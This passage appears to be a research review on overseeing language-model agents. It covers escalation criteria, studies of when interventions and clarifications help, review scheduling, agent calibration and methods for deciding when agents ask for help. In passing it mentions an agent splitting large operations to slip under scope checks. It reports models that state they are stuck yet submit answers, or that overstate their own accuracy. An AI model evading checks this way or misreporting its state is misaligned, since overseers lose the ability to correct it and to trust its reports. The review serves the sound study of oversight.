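Rating an action still requires estimating its consequences, and a language-model agent has no Q-function that an overseer could trust to estimate harm. It typically generates its next action as text without calculating the future reward of each alternative. A developer could train a separate model to predict reward, but the reward usually measures task success, and the predictions would not account for harms that the reward leaves out. Serious accidents are also rare, so the model would have few examples of them to learn from.

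Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan explain why uncertainty is not an adequate replacement in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*. A student in an unfamiliar state may need no advice because every plausible estimate favours the same action, while in a familiar state a small change in the estimates may change which action looks best.

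Overseers need rougher signs of danger. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats supervising many agents as a problem of allocating attention and calls for clear escalation policies, meaning criteria for when an agent should pause and hand a decision to a human. These criteria could include whether anyone can undo the action, how much it affects, and whether its effects reach beyond the task.

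Irreversibility comes closest to what made importance useful in Pac-Man, where a mistake near a ghost ends the game. Software can often detect it from the type of action, such as a payment, an email or the deletion of data that has no backup. But most emails are harmless, so a rule that stops every irreversible action will raise many false alarms. The rule will also miss some harmful actions that look reversible. An agent that publishes a password can take the page down, but by then someone may have copied the password.

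The scope of an action is sometimes easy to measure in advance. Software can count the rows a database command would delete before it runs, and a command meant for one customer that matches 40,000 deserves review whatever the agent's reasons. But the size of an action doesn't always reflect its importance. A routine clean-up may remove thousands of temporary files, while a one-line change to the access rules can expose an entire system. An agent may also split a large operation into many small ones, so the count should cover the whole session.

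Checking for effects outside the task can reveal harms that neither the reward nor a count of rows would show. For example, an agent repairing a failing software test has no obvious reason to change the billing settings. This sign is the hardest to automate because someone has to judge what the task includes, and instructions are rarely complete. The repair may require changing code that other teams use. Restricted accounts and lists of permitted websites let software check part of this.

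All these signs measure the stakes, not how likely the agent is to be wrong, so they resemble importance more than expected loss. Most of the actions they flag will be fine, and people get used to that. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee described paying less attention as the requests became familiar, and 25.2% of survey respondents felt that their attention was limited or had declined over time. Requiring two signs together, such as an irreversible action that also affects something outside the task, would reduce the number of flags but miss more harm. A team could apply each combination to records of past sessions to estimate how much harm it catches per review.

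### Whether stepping in helps

An AI agent has to interpret the guidance it receives, and that guidance may lead it to abandon a sound plan. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured how often interventions rescue a failing task and how often they ruin one that would have succeeded. They trained a small language model as a critic to estimate, from an agent's steps, the probability that it would fail. When that probability exceeded 60%, the system either undid the latest action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times in a task of at most 15 actions.

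The critic predicted failure well. Given a random example from a failed run and one from a successful run, it would assign the failed one a higher probability of failure about 94% of the time. Yet its interventions did not improve any of the three agents on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. With interventions, the agent built on the model GLM-4.7 at best matched the 70.3% success rate it had without them. The one built on MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to 38.5% even with the least harmful version of the interventions.

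To explain this, Vasudev and colleagues use three quantities. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails when left alone, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of its successes that intervention ruins. The success rate then changes by:

p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervention helps on balance only if the agent's failure rate p is greater than d / (r + d), where r is the share of failures it rescues and d is the share of successes it ruins. In a pilot on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, an agent built on Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. Intervention rescued about 12% of its failures and ruined about 56% of its successes. The threshold was therefore 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%, so intervention should have helped a little. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best version raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. At the same rates of rescue and ruin, an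 agent that failed only half its tasks would have lost 22 percentage points. Capable agents are at particular risk because they have few failures to rescue and many successes to ruin. The pilot's rates are rough, because 50 tasks contain only about five successes per run.

Better timing made little difference. On HotPotQA, the Qwen agent succeeded 57% of the time on its own and 51% with the critic. When the system intervened equally often but ignored the critic's predictions, the agent succeeded 49% of the time. Banning interventions before step 5 gave 53%. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, on questions that the agent would otherwise have answered correctly straight away. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction of failures would have raised success by only 4 to 8 percentage points.

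These interventions gave the agent no new information. A warning of probable failure doesn't tell the agent what is wrong. Vasudev and colleagues also tried replacing the warning with a specific explanation, but the agent's own model wrote it. The Qwen agent did better with the explanation than with the warning, though still worse than with no intervention, while MiniMax's success rate fell to 24.7%. A human overseer can often supply a fact that the agent cannot find out. The results are therefore a reason to avoid vague warnings and needless retries, but they are weaker evidence about informed corrections. They also don't justify letting dangerous commands run. An overseer may prefer to block a deletion even if the task then fails.

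### Selective advice against early advice

Choosing when to give guidance is worthwhile only if it helps more than giving the same amount at the start. Shihab and colleagues compared the two approaches using a reinforcement-learning student in BabyAI, a grid world where the student follows written instructions. The student could request advice from a language model, either the 1.5-billion-parameter or the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

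Before each call, a controller predicts the answers the advisor might give and what the student would do after each one, then estimates how much reward the call would add. It subtracts a margin for error and makes the call only if the remainder is at least as large as the call's price. Unlike expected loss, this estimate allows for the possibility that the advice is wrong or that the student doesn't follow it.

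The table gives the results with the smaller advisor in two tasks, GoToObj and GoToLocal. Returns and total calls are averages over 20 runs of 60 episodes each.

| When the student asks | GoToObj: return | GoToObj: calls | GoToLocal: return | GoToLocal: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| When uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
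| When the estimated value exceeds the price | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

Constant querying was worse than no advice in both tasks. The advisor often named a poor action, and the student followed the advice at nearly every step instead of its own improving policy. The selective rule made over 97% fewer calls than constant querying. In GoToObj it also raised the return over that of an unadvised student, by 0.029 ± 0.016 with the smaller advisor and 0.030 ± 0.015 with the larger one. In GoToLocal it made no detectable difference with either advisor. The controller still made about 60 calls there, so it did not detect that they weren't helping.

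Shihab and colleagues then held the number of calls equal to separate the effect of timing from the effect of asking less often. They compared the selective rule with random timing and an early schedule, in both tasks and with both advisors.

- The selective rule beat random timing in only one of the four settings, GoToObj with the smaller advisor, where the returns were 0.116 and 0.097.
- It did not beat the early schedule in any of the four. The largest difference in its favour was 0.010 ± 0.018.

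Even the single win over random timing is uncertain. Shihab and colleagues state that it remains significant after correcting for 20 comparisons, but this is hard to reconcile with their interval of 0.019 ± 0.018, which barely excludes zero. The comparison with the early schedule is also too imprecise to rule out an advantage of up to 0.028, about as large as the selective rule's gain over no advice. Timing may still matter, but the experiment gives no good evidence that it does.

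The controller did provide a reasonable number of calls. The early schedule borrowed that number, which someone without the controller would have to guess. In a test across five tasks, a fixed budget chosen on four of them and applied to the fifth fell short of that task's best budget by 0.0078 on average. The controller came within 0.002 with either advisor, though Shihab and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures. Raising the price per call also reduced the number of calls. In GoToObj, the student made 4.16 calls per episode at a price of zero, 0.56 at 0.01 and none at 0.05. If the advisor were a person, the price could represent the burden of an interruption.

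Errors in the controller's estimates probably help explain why it failed to beat an early schedule. When it expected a call to help, its margin for error was large enough only 47% of the time, against a target of 90%. A more careful calibration raised this to 85%. In a small artificial task where Shihab and colleagues could calculate the true value of a call, the controller clearly beat a student without advice while making only 0.12 calls per episode, compared with 7.8 for constant advice. Choosing when to give advice can therefore work when the value of advice is known, but real overseers don't know it.

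Shihab and colleagues did not test importance advising, but their results are consistent with its narrow lead over early advising in 2013. Mistake correcting did much better in Pac-Man. It requires seeing what the agent is about to do, which an overseer of an AI agent usually can, so selective guidance may help more in that setting than the BabyAI results suggest.

### When a late answer is still useful

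An AI agent that is already capable when it starts may still need early guidance, because its later work builds on its first assumptions. If a user asks for a quarterly report and means fiscal quarters, an agent that assumes calendar quarters may spend 30 actions on the wrong table.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how the value of a clarification changes as the work proceeds. The study used 84 task variants with incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that a fully informed agent would need. The agent received the information in a casual message from the user, without having to ask. It concerned the *goal* (what to produce), the *input* (which data to use), a *constraint* (a rule or limit) or the *context*.

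Gulati and colleagues expected the value to fall as the agent commits itself:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of actions so far that depend on the missing information. If three quarters of them do, at most a quarter of the value remains, because in the model those actions can't be undone. Gulati and colleagues predicted that a missing goal would affect almost everything from the first step, while a missing input would affect only the steps that use it.

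The table shows the share of tasks in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use external tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software.

| Tasks and missing information | Never told | Told at the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
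| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, while information about the input stays useful until about halfway. The clearest support is in the first row, where success drops from 0.78 to 0.50 between 10% and 30%. In one of these tasks, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet, and the agents chose the wrong file format by default. A clarification at the 10% mark fixed this. When it came at halfway, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had finished in the wrong format.

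The contrast between goal and input is weaker than this conclusion suggests. On MCP-Atlas, a clarification 30% of the way through the task keeps about a quarter of the benefit it had at 10%, whether the goal or the input was missing. The claim that input information remains useful until halfway rests, on MCP-Atlas, on the difference between 0.36 and 0.33, from only 28 combinations of task and model. The kind of work seems to matter more. In software repair, even an answer at 90% was better than none for all three kinds of information in the table, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code until it submits it. This result contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking.

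The other results don't settle the question, because agents rarely succeeded in the third set of tasks, TheAgentCompany, even with full information, and too few tasks had missing context. The percentages also make the early window sound longer than it is. The MCP-Atlas tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark comes after the first or second.

Allowed to choose when to ask questions, the agents asked late or not at all. Gulati and colleagues ran 100 sessions with each of three models from late 2025 and told the models that important details might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. An overseer who waits for the agent's question may therefore answer it after much of the work is done.

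A clarification at the start can help much more than the early interventions that Vasudev and colleagues tested. This is probably because a clarification gives the agent new information, while a warning on the first step only casts doubt on a plan that may be sound.

### How to space reviews

An overseer may also review a long piece of work several times. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026), Luo and Ding ask where to place a fixed number of reviews when an agent builds a document or web page in stages. Their model assumes that the agent drifts further from what the person wants the longer it works alone. A review lets the agent revise everything so far, which removes a fixed share of the error, but it costs more later on because there is more to read. The best schedule minimises:

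total loss = error summed over all stages + cost summed over all reviews

Luo and Ding prove that the gaps between reviews in the best schedule never get shorter. Suppose an agent works in ten stages, with three reviews that each remove 80% of the error in the stages they cover. With one plausible setting for the effort of reading, the best schedule is to review after stages 1, 4 and 9, for a total loss of 11. Reviewing after stages 2, 5 and 8 gives a loss of 12, and reviewing after stages 1, 2 and 3 gives 31, because the last seven stages go unchecked.

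Early reviews are better in this model only because the overseer has less to read. If reviews took no effort, the best schedule would space them almost evenly, for instance after stages 3, 6 and 10. The principle therefore doesn't imply that early guidance helps the agent more. It also applies less well when the overseer can read just the latest changes, since a late review then needn't take more effort than an early one.

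Luo and Ding tested five schedules, each with three reviews, using language models as the agent, the "human" reviewer and the judge. For 40 literature reviews, the five schedules scored between 4.86 and 5.06 out of 10, with standard errors of 0.12 to 0.18, compared with 3.93 without review. Reviews clearly helped, but their timing made no detectable difference to quality. Timing did affect how much the reviewer had to read, from 511 tokens (short pieces of text) for the earliest schedule to 1,797 for the latest.

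Timing had more effect in the test on ten web pages. The schedule with reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6 scored 7.74, evenly spaced reviews scored 7.56, and reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9 scored 6.58. Reviews after the first three stages scored 6.21, the lowest of the five schedules. These results are a weak test of the principle, because four of the five schedules satisfy it, including the best and the worst. They suggest that an overseer should not use every review at the start.

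The model also leaves out irreversible actions. A reviewer can later improve an earlier paragraph but can't recall a sent email. Shihab, Gulati, Luo and their co-authors judge timing by how well the student or agent does its task, so their results don't show how well giving guidance early prevents harm. An agent can issue a dangerous command at the end of a session, long after an early schedule has used up the guidance budget.

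Suppose an agent's task is to remove inactive customers from a database. The overseer should settle what "inactive" means before the agent starts, because every later step depends on it. The plan review is a natural time to do this. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they often have something to correct at that stage. The deletion may come hundreds of actions later, and it needs its own check even if the plan was good, because the agent may have turned the definition into a command that matches the wrong customers.

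## Whether an agent can judge when it needs help

An agent may take hundreds of steps that its user never sees between agreeing on what "inactive" means and deleting the customers. The agent processes every step, so if it could recognise the ones it was likely to get wrong, it could ask about those, and the user would only have to look when asked. How well this works depends on the agent's *self-assessment*, its estimate of whether it needs help. A poor self-assessment can be worse than none, as in Amir and colleagues' experiments, where student agents that asked when uncertain learned less than those that asked at random.

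### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

An agent could base its requests on any of these:

- *Uncertainty* is how undecided the agent is, for example how widely its estimates of the right answer spread.
- *Unfamiliarity* is how little the situation resembles those it has met before.
- *Probability of error* is the chance that the action it has chosen is wrong.
- *Value of help* is how much the result would improve, on average, if it asked the helper who is available.

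An agent should ask when the value of help outweighs the burden of asking. People use the other three quantities as substitutes because the value of help is hard to measure. Four invented cases, all involving an agent preparing a sales report, show how these quantities can diverge.

| Situation | Uncertainty | Unfamiliarity | Probability of error | Value of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wavers between two equally good chart layouts that it often uses | High | Low | Low | Low |
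| It opens a file in a new format, and the documentation explains everything | Low | High | Low | Low |
| It has to forecast an exchange rate, a routine task, and the user knows no more than it does | High | Low | High | Low |
| It assumes calendar quarters, as usual, but the company uses fiscal ones | Low | Low | High | High |

Every pair of columns differs in at least one row. The last row is the most dangerous for the user because the agent is confident and sees nothing new, even though asking one question would have saved the report.

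### Signals from the game experiments

Research on action advising began with uncertainty and unfamiliarity, which a student can compute for itself. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave the student a neural network that produces five estimates of each Q-value. The estimates differ at first and converge as the student gains experience, so their variance indicates how much the student still has to learn about a state. The student asks for advice when the variance exceeds a fixed threshold.

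With this signal, a student doesn't ask for help when its five estimates agree that two moves are equally good, so it avoids the needless requests that Amir and colleagues' uncertain students made in quiet corridors. The variance is also meant to exclude the effects of chance. In one test, a student next to a hole falls in 25% of the time whatever it does. Once the student has learned these odds, advice about them doesn't help.

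In that test, a simple grid world, the students that asked for advice when uncertain did as well as students that received importance advising, and they used less advice. In the video game Pong, they outperformed those students, again with less advice. Da Silva and colleagues assume, however, that the uncertainty estimate is accurate. Five estimates can agree on a wrong value if the student has never tried the better route.

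Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020) produced this failure on purpose in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*. Their students trained in a small maze for 100,000 steps, with a teacher available only after the first 25,000. By then the students had practised so much that little seemed uncertain or unfamiliar, although they had settled on a poor policy. Students that used uncertainty or unfamiliarity to decide when to ask for advice failed to learn from the teacher.

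Ilhan and colleagues fixed this by measuring how much a state differs from those in which the student has already *received advice*. They trained a neural network to reproduce the output of a second network with fixed random weights, using only advised states. Its error is large for states unlike those it has trained on. Practice without advice therefore left the error high, and the students learned from the teacher that arrived late. But the error doesn't measure whether the student still needs advice, so a student will ask about a state it handles perfectly if nobody has advised it there.

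An AI agent's user also starts teaching it late, after most of its training is finished. By then the agent may have settled on habits, such as assuming that "quarter" means a calendar quarter, that make it confident in cases where this user would correct it.

Two later methods address other weaknesses. In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sahir and Das, 2022), the student also learns a model of the teacher and can ask only when both the student and this model are uncertain. A question adds little if the student can already predict the answer, so this rule comes closer to measuring the value of help. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a signal computed by an error-prone student inherits the student's errors, so they use a separate model to judge how similar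 states are.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the agent's chosen action is wrong with probability p, a wrong action causes a loss L, and asking costs c. Suppose also that the helper always gives the right answer. Acting alone then costs p × L on average, and asking costs c. The agent should ask when

p × L > c, which is the same as p > c / L

With a loss of 20 and a cost of 1, an agent should ask for help when its chance of being wrong is above 1/20, or 5%. An agent that is 94% sure of its action should therefore ask, even though it is probably right.

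The rule works only if the agent has an accurate estimate of p, its chance of error. If an agent errs in 20% of cases, acting alone loses an average of 0.2 × 20 = 4 per case, while asking loses 1, so it should always ask. But if it estimates its chance of error at 3%, it calculates an expected loss of only 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 from acting alone. It therefore never asks and loses an average of 4 per case instead of 1.

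Misjudgement in the other direction does less harm. An agent that errs 1% of the time but reports 10% always asks, and loses 1 per case where acting alone would have lost 0.2 on average. A needless question wastes at most 1, while an overconfident agent can lose up to 19 more per case than it had to. When mistakes do much more harm than questions, it is better for an agent to overestimate its chance of error than to underestimate it. This may no longer hold if the user receives so many questions that they stop reading properly, because each new question then makes the other answers worse and c is no longer 1.

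The usual test of self-assessment is *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and actual success rate, but a perfectly calibrated agent can still fail to ask for help when it should. Suppose a tenth of an agent's cases are of a difficult kind on which it errs 40% of the time, and it never errs on the rest. If it reports its overall error rate of 4% every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but it never reaches the 5% threshold for asking and loses 0.8 per case. An agent that could recognise the difficult cases would ask only on those and lose 0.1 per case. An overseer should therefore also check whether the agent's confidence is lower in the cases it gets wrong.

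Real helpers make mistakes too. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a small language model that can hand its task to a larger one, and includes the chance q that the helper is right. Asking then costs c + (1 − q) × L, so the agent should ask when

p > c / L + (1 − q)

With a helper who is right 90% of the time, the threshold in the example rises from 5% to 15%. Here q should be the helper's success rate on the cases where the agent needs help, which may be much lower than its overall rate. In a test on 257 short programming tasks, the larger model solved 80.9% overall but only 55.7% of those the smaller model had failed. An agent that used the overall figure would overestimate the benefit of asking about the hardest tasks.

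Shaikh also proves that, if the agent uses the right threshold, the average extra cost from poor self-assessment is at most L times the average gap between the agent's estimated and true chances of success. In the example above, the agent was wrong by 17 percentage points, so the limit is 20 × 0.17 = 3.4. The actual extra cost was 3.

Shaikh concludes from this result that better calibration matters more than a cleverer decision rule. In a simulation that illustrates this, Shaikh made some of the small model's failures produce the same signals as its successes. When 30% of the failures looked like this, final accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of cases handed to the larger model also fell, from 47% to 37%, because the small model appeared confident. An overseer who counted only requests for help might have thought the system was improving.

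### Confidence during a task

Shaikh's programming test shows how a model's self-assessment changes as it works. A statistical model used the probabilities that the small model assigned to each piece of text to estimate whether the finished program would pass its tests. Given one successful and one failed program, the estimate ranked them correctly about 51% of the time near the start, barely better than chance, and 76% of the time at the end. Between about a quarter and half of the way through, the probabilities for the latest text alone became useless for prediction and briefly pointed the wrong way, because the small model assigned high probabilities to some failing programs. The running average over everything written so far was more reliable.

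Even this imperfect estimate was useful. The system handed over a task as soon as the estimated chance of success fell below 50%. It handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the success rate rose from 62.3% to 74.7%. The test was small, with one pair of models, one set of tasks and a single run. It also didn't examine whether worse calibration reduces the benefit in real models, so only the mathematics and the simulation support that claim.

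The weak start matters because Gulati and colleagues found that some clarifications lose most of their value after the first tenth of the work. An agent may therefore be worst at judging whether it needs help when help would be most useful. Writing a short program differs from a long task with tools, so the timing may not carry over. Still, the weak start is one reason not to let the agent decide whether to ask questions early on.

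### Thresholds that nobody chose

The asking rule separates an agent's estimate of its chance of error from the threshold at which it asks. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured both in eight language models. The models made yes-or-no predictions about real human decisions and outcomes, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, or whether readers would call a comment toxic. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

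To measure the threshold, the researchers told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was for that kind of case, for example that 91% of applicants with high credit scores got their loans. They varied this figure and fitted a line to find the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. Under the asking rule, this accuracy should equal 1 − c / L, so it implies how many times worse the model treats an error than a question. The last column below shows this ratio.

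| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied loss from an error, if a question costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None fits |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None fits |

None of these thresholds is wrong, because the researchers had not yet told the models how serious an error would be. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get an agent that acts on predictions little better than chance, even though the company had not decided that errors matter less. Model size doesn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, but the larger GPT model escalated less readily. The thresholds are rough estimates, since several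 models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose. Thresholds over 100% come from extending the fitted line beyond any possible accuracy.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's belief about its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred belief of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But across individual types of case, its inferred belief ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments. An overseer who knew only the averages would have trusted it on comments it was likely to misjudge.

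The thresholds were fairly easy to correct. The researchers told two of the models that an error is four times as bad as a question, which makes 75% the right threshold. They then counted how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning before the choice | 61.9% | 73.2% |
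| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked better still. The researchers trained the Qwen model on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt, calculating the expected loss and comparing it with the cost of asking. In the tests, the model made the right choice 98% to 100% of the time, including on film preferences, which were not part of the training.

The trained model still needed someone to supply the accuracy figure, which nobody can do in most real tasks. Without it, the share of right choices fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% at a cost ratio of four, where the choice depends most on the exact figure. The model did the same arithmetic but with an invented accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Training had taught it to apply a threshold but not how likely it was to be wrong.

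### Gaps that appear during the work

An agent that predicts hotel cancellations has all the information it will get, and only has to decide whether to trust its answer. In longer tasks, an agent also has to notice when information is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 tasks, half of them SQL database queries and half repairs to real software. People removed or obscured three to five pieces of necessary information in each task. One database task, for instance, is to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races, with no definition of "quick". Other tasks contain requests with several plausible meanings, or contradictory instructions.

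The agent could ask a simulated human, played by a language model, questions. If a question concerned one of the gaps, the simulated human supplied the missing information. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant question". The designers kept only tasks that agents almost never solved by guessing, so an agent had to find every gap to succeed.

According to the paper's summary, the models solved 75–89% of tasks when given full information. When they had to decide whether to ask, the best result was 38% in SQL and 12% in software. In the detailed results, these figures are 39.3% and 9.4%. The table counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

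| Model and type of task | Solved with full information | Solved when deciding whether to ask | Gaps found | Questions that concerned a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4, SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
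| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The fall in solved tasks understates the agents' judgement, because missing one gap fails the whole task. An agent that finds each gap 61% of the time, independently, would find all four gaps in a task only about 14% of the time. The share of gaps found is a fairer measure, but it is also low. In software, no model found more than about 36%. The benchmark also contains only tasks with gaps that nobody could guess. In ordinary work, an agent's assumption is often right, and asking about it would waste the user's time.

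The agent finds most of the gaps only after it starts work. Without access to the database, Claude found 11% of the gaps in the SQL tasks, compared with 61% with access. An agent that may ask questions only before it starts would therefore miss most of what it needs to know. The overseer can settle the goal in advance, but has to be available later for gaps like the undefined pit stop.

The main score, Ask-F1, combines the share of gaps found (recall) with the share of questions that concerned a gap (precision):

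Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 penalises agents that ask about everything. An agent that finds four of five gaps with 50 questions has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. But the score ignores how much harm each error does. Suppose, as before, that each missed gap counts as a loss of 20 and each question as a loss of 1. The agent that asks 50 questions and misses one gap loses 70. An agent that asks one perfect question and misses the other four gaps loses 81, yet it scores 33%. A team that chooses an agent by Ask-F1 could therefore pick the one that does more damage, although someone who has to answer 50 questions may count each as a loss of more than 1.

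### How the models fail

The models differed in what went wrong. Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed attempts.

The GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs. In SQL, 73–93% of their tool-use failures came from calling the right tool with the wrong details. Giving them a way to ask for help changed little because they seldom detected a gap in their information.

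In 45% of its failures classified as failures of alignment, Claude Opus 4.6 stated in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. The analysis also covers attempts in which agents had no way to ask for help, so some of these cases may reflect a lack of options rather than poor judgement.

Gemini 3.1 Pro asked questions more often on SQL tasks, but *HiL-Bench*, a shorter account by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), describes the model's questions as too vague to get the information it needed. On software tasks it asked too rarely, as the GPT models did.

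Elfeki and colleagues reduced these failures by training Qwen3 32B, a smaller model, with reinforcement learning. The model earned 0.3 points for each question about a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it earned up to one more point in proportion to the share of gaps it had found. On 30 SQL tasks and 30 software tasks it had not trained on, the model solved more tasks than before, and its Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points in SQL and 17 in software. Models trained on only one type of task also improved on the other, though by less.

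These rewards determine how likely a question must be to succeed before it is worth asking. In a task with four gaps, finding one adds 0.3 at once and 0.25 at the end, while a useless question subtracts 0.1. Asking raises the expected reward if the chance of success is above 0.1 / 0.65, or about 15%. A developer who wants an agent to ask more or less often could change these numbers.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone, because the gains carried over from one type of task to the other. Their test can't exclude a simpler explanation. Every task of both types contained three to five gaps, so the model may partly have learned that there is always something to ask. Testing the trained model on tasks with no gaps, where every question is wasted, would help distinguish these explanations.

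### Limiting missed help

An overseer may not know the loss from an error or the agent's chance of making one. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that requires neither. The agent asks for help as rarely as possible while keeping *missed help* within a limit. Missed help is the share of cases where the agent acts alone, among those where help would have made the result materially better. If help would materially improve 50 of 1,000 decisions and the limit is 10%, the agent may act alone in at most five of the 50.

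They prove that the best policy is to ask for help whenever the probability that it would improve the result exceeds some threshold. This probability depends on the helper as well as the agent. In the earlier example, an agent forecasting an exchange rate may be very likely to be wrong, but it has no reason to ask a user who knows no more than it does.

Missed help is hard to count, because nobody learns what the helper would have said when the agent doesn't ask. Kiyani and colleagues solve this with a small share of random requests. Their system works as follows:

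1. The agent produces an answer on its own.
2. A separate program scores how likely help is to improve that answer.
3. If the score reaches the current threshold, the agent asks. If it doesn't, the agent still asks with a small fixed probability.
4. After each request, the system compares the answers with and without help. If help made the difference, it adjusts the threshold. It can also use every comparison to improve the score.

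If the agent asks for help in a random 5% of low-scoring cases, each one where help turns out to matter represents about 20 such cases. The system can use this to estimate how much useful help it misses.

The method guarantees that the missed share will not exceed the limit by more than a certain allowance, but this allowance is large for the number of cases a person could handle. If the agent asks in 10% of low-scoring cases, the allowance at 95% confidence is more than 65 percentage points after 1,000 cases in which help would have mattered, and still about 6 points after 100,000. The error rates in the experiments settled near their targets without that many cases, but a single overseer shouldn't rely on the guarantee itself.

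Kiyani and colleagues compared the system with models that decided for themselves when to ask for help. The experiments covered medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and difficult mathematics, with three models for each. The researchers set the system's limit on missed help to the share each model missed when deciding for itself, then compared the number of requests. Using a score learned from the text of the task, the system made fewer requests in all 12 combinations of model and task. The model's own confidence was an unreliable score, sometimes leading to fewer requests than the model's own decisions and sometimes to many more.

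This suggests that a separate program, given feedback, can judge when an agent needs help better than the agent can. The evidence comes from older and smaller models, such as GPT-4o-mini, and the helpers were databases, stored answers and a stronger model rather than busy people. The rule also counts every missed case equally. An agent could stay within a 10% limit and still miss a harmful deletion, so an overseer would need a stricter limit, or a fixed check, for dangerous actions.

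The random requests are useful even without the rest of the system. An overseer can have the agent submit a few decisions it was ready to make alone and record how often the answer changes what the agent does.

### Failing to notice and failing to act

An agent that doesn't ask for help may have missed a gap in its knowledge, or noticed it and gone on anyway. The results for the GPT models and Claude suggest that both are common. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also found that a model's confidence is a poor guide to its threshold for escalating. Mixtral 8x7B overestimated its accuracy but still escalated nearly everything, while GPT-5-mini slightly underestimated its accuracy on most types of case but escalated little.

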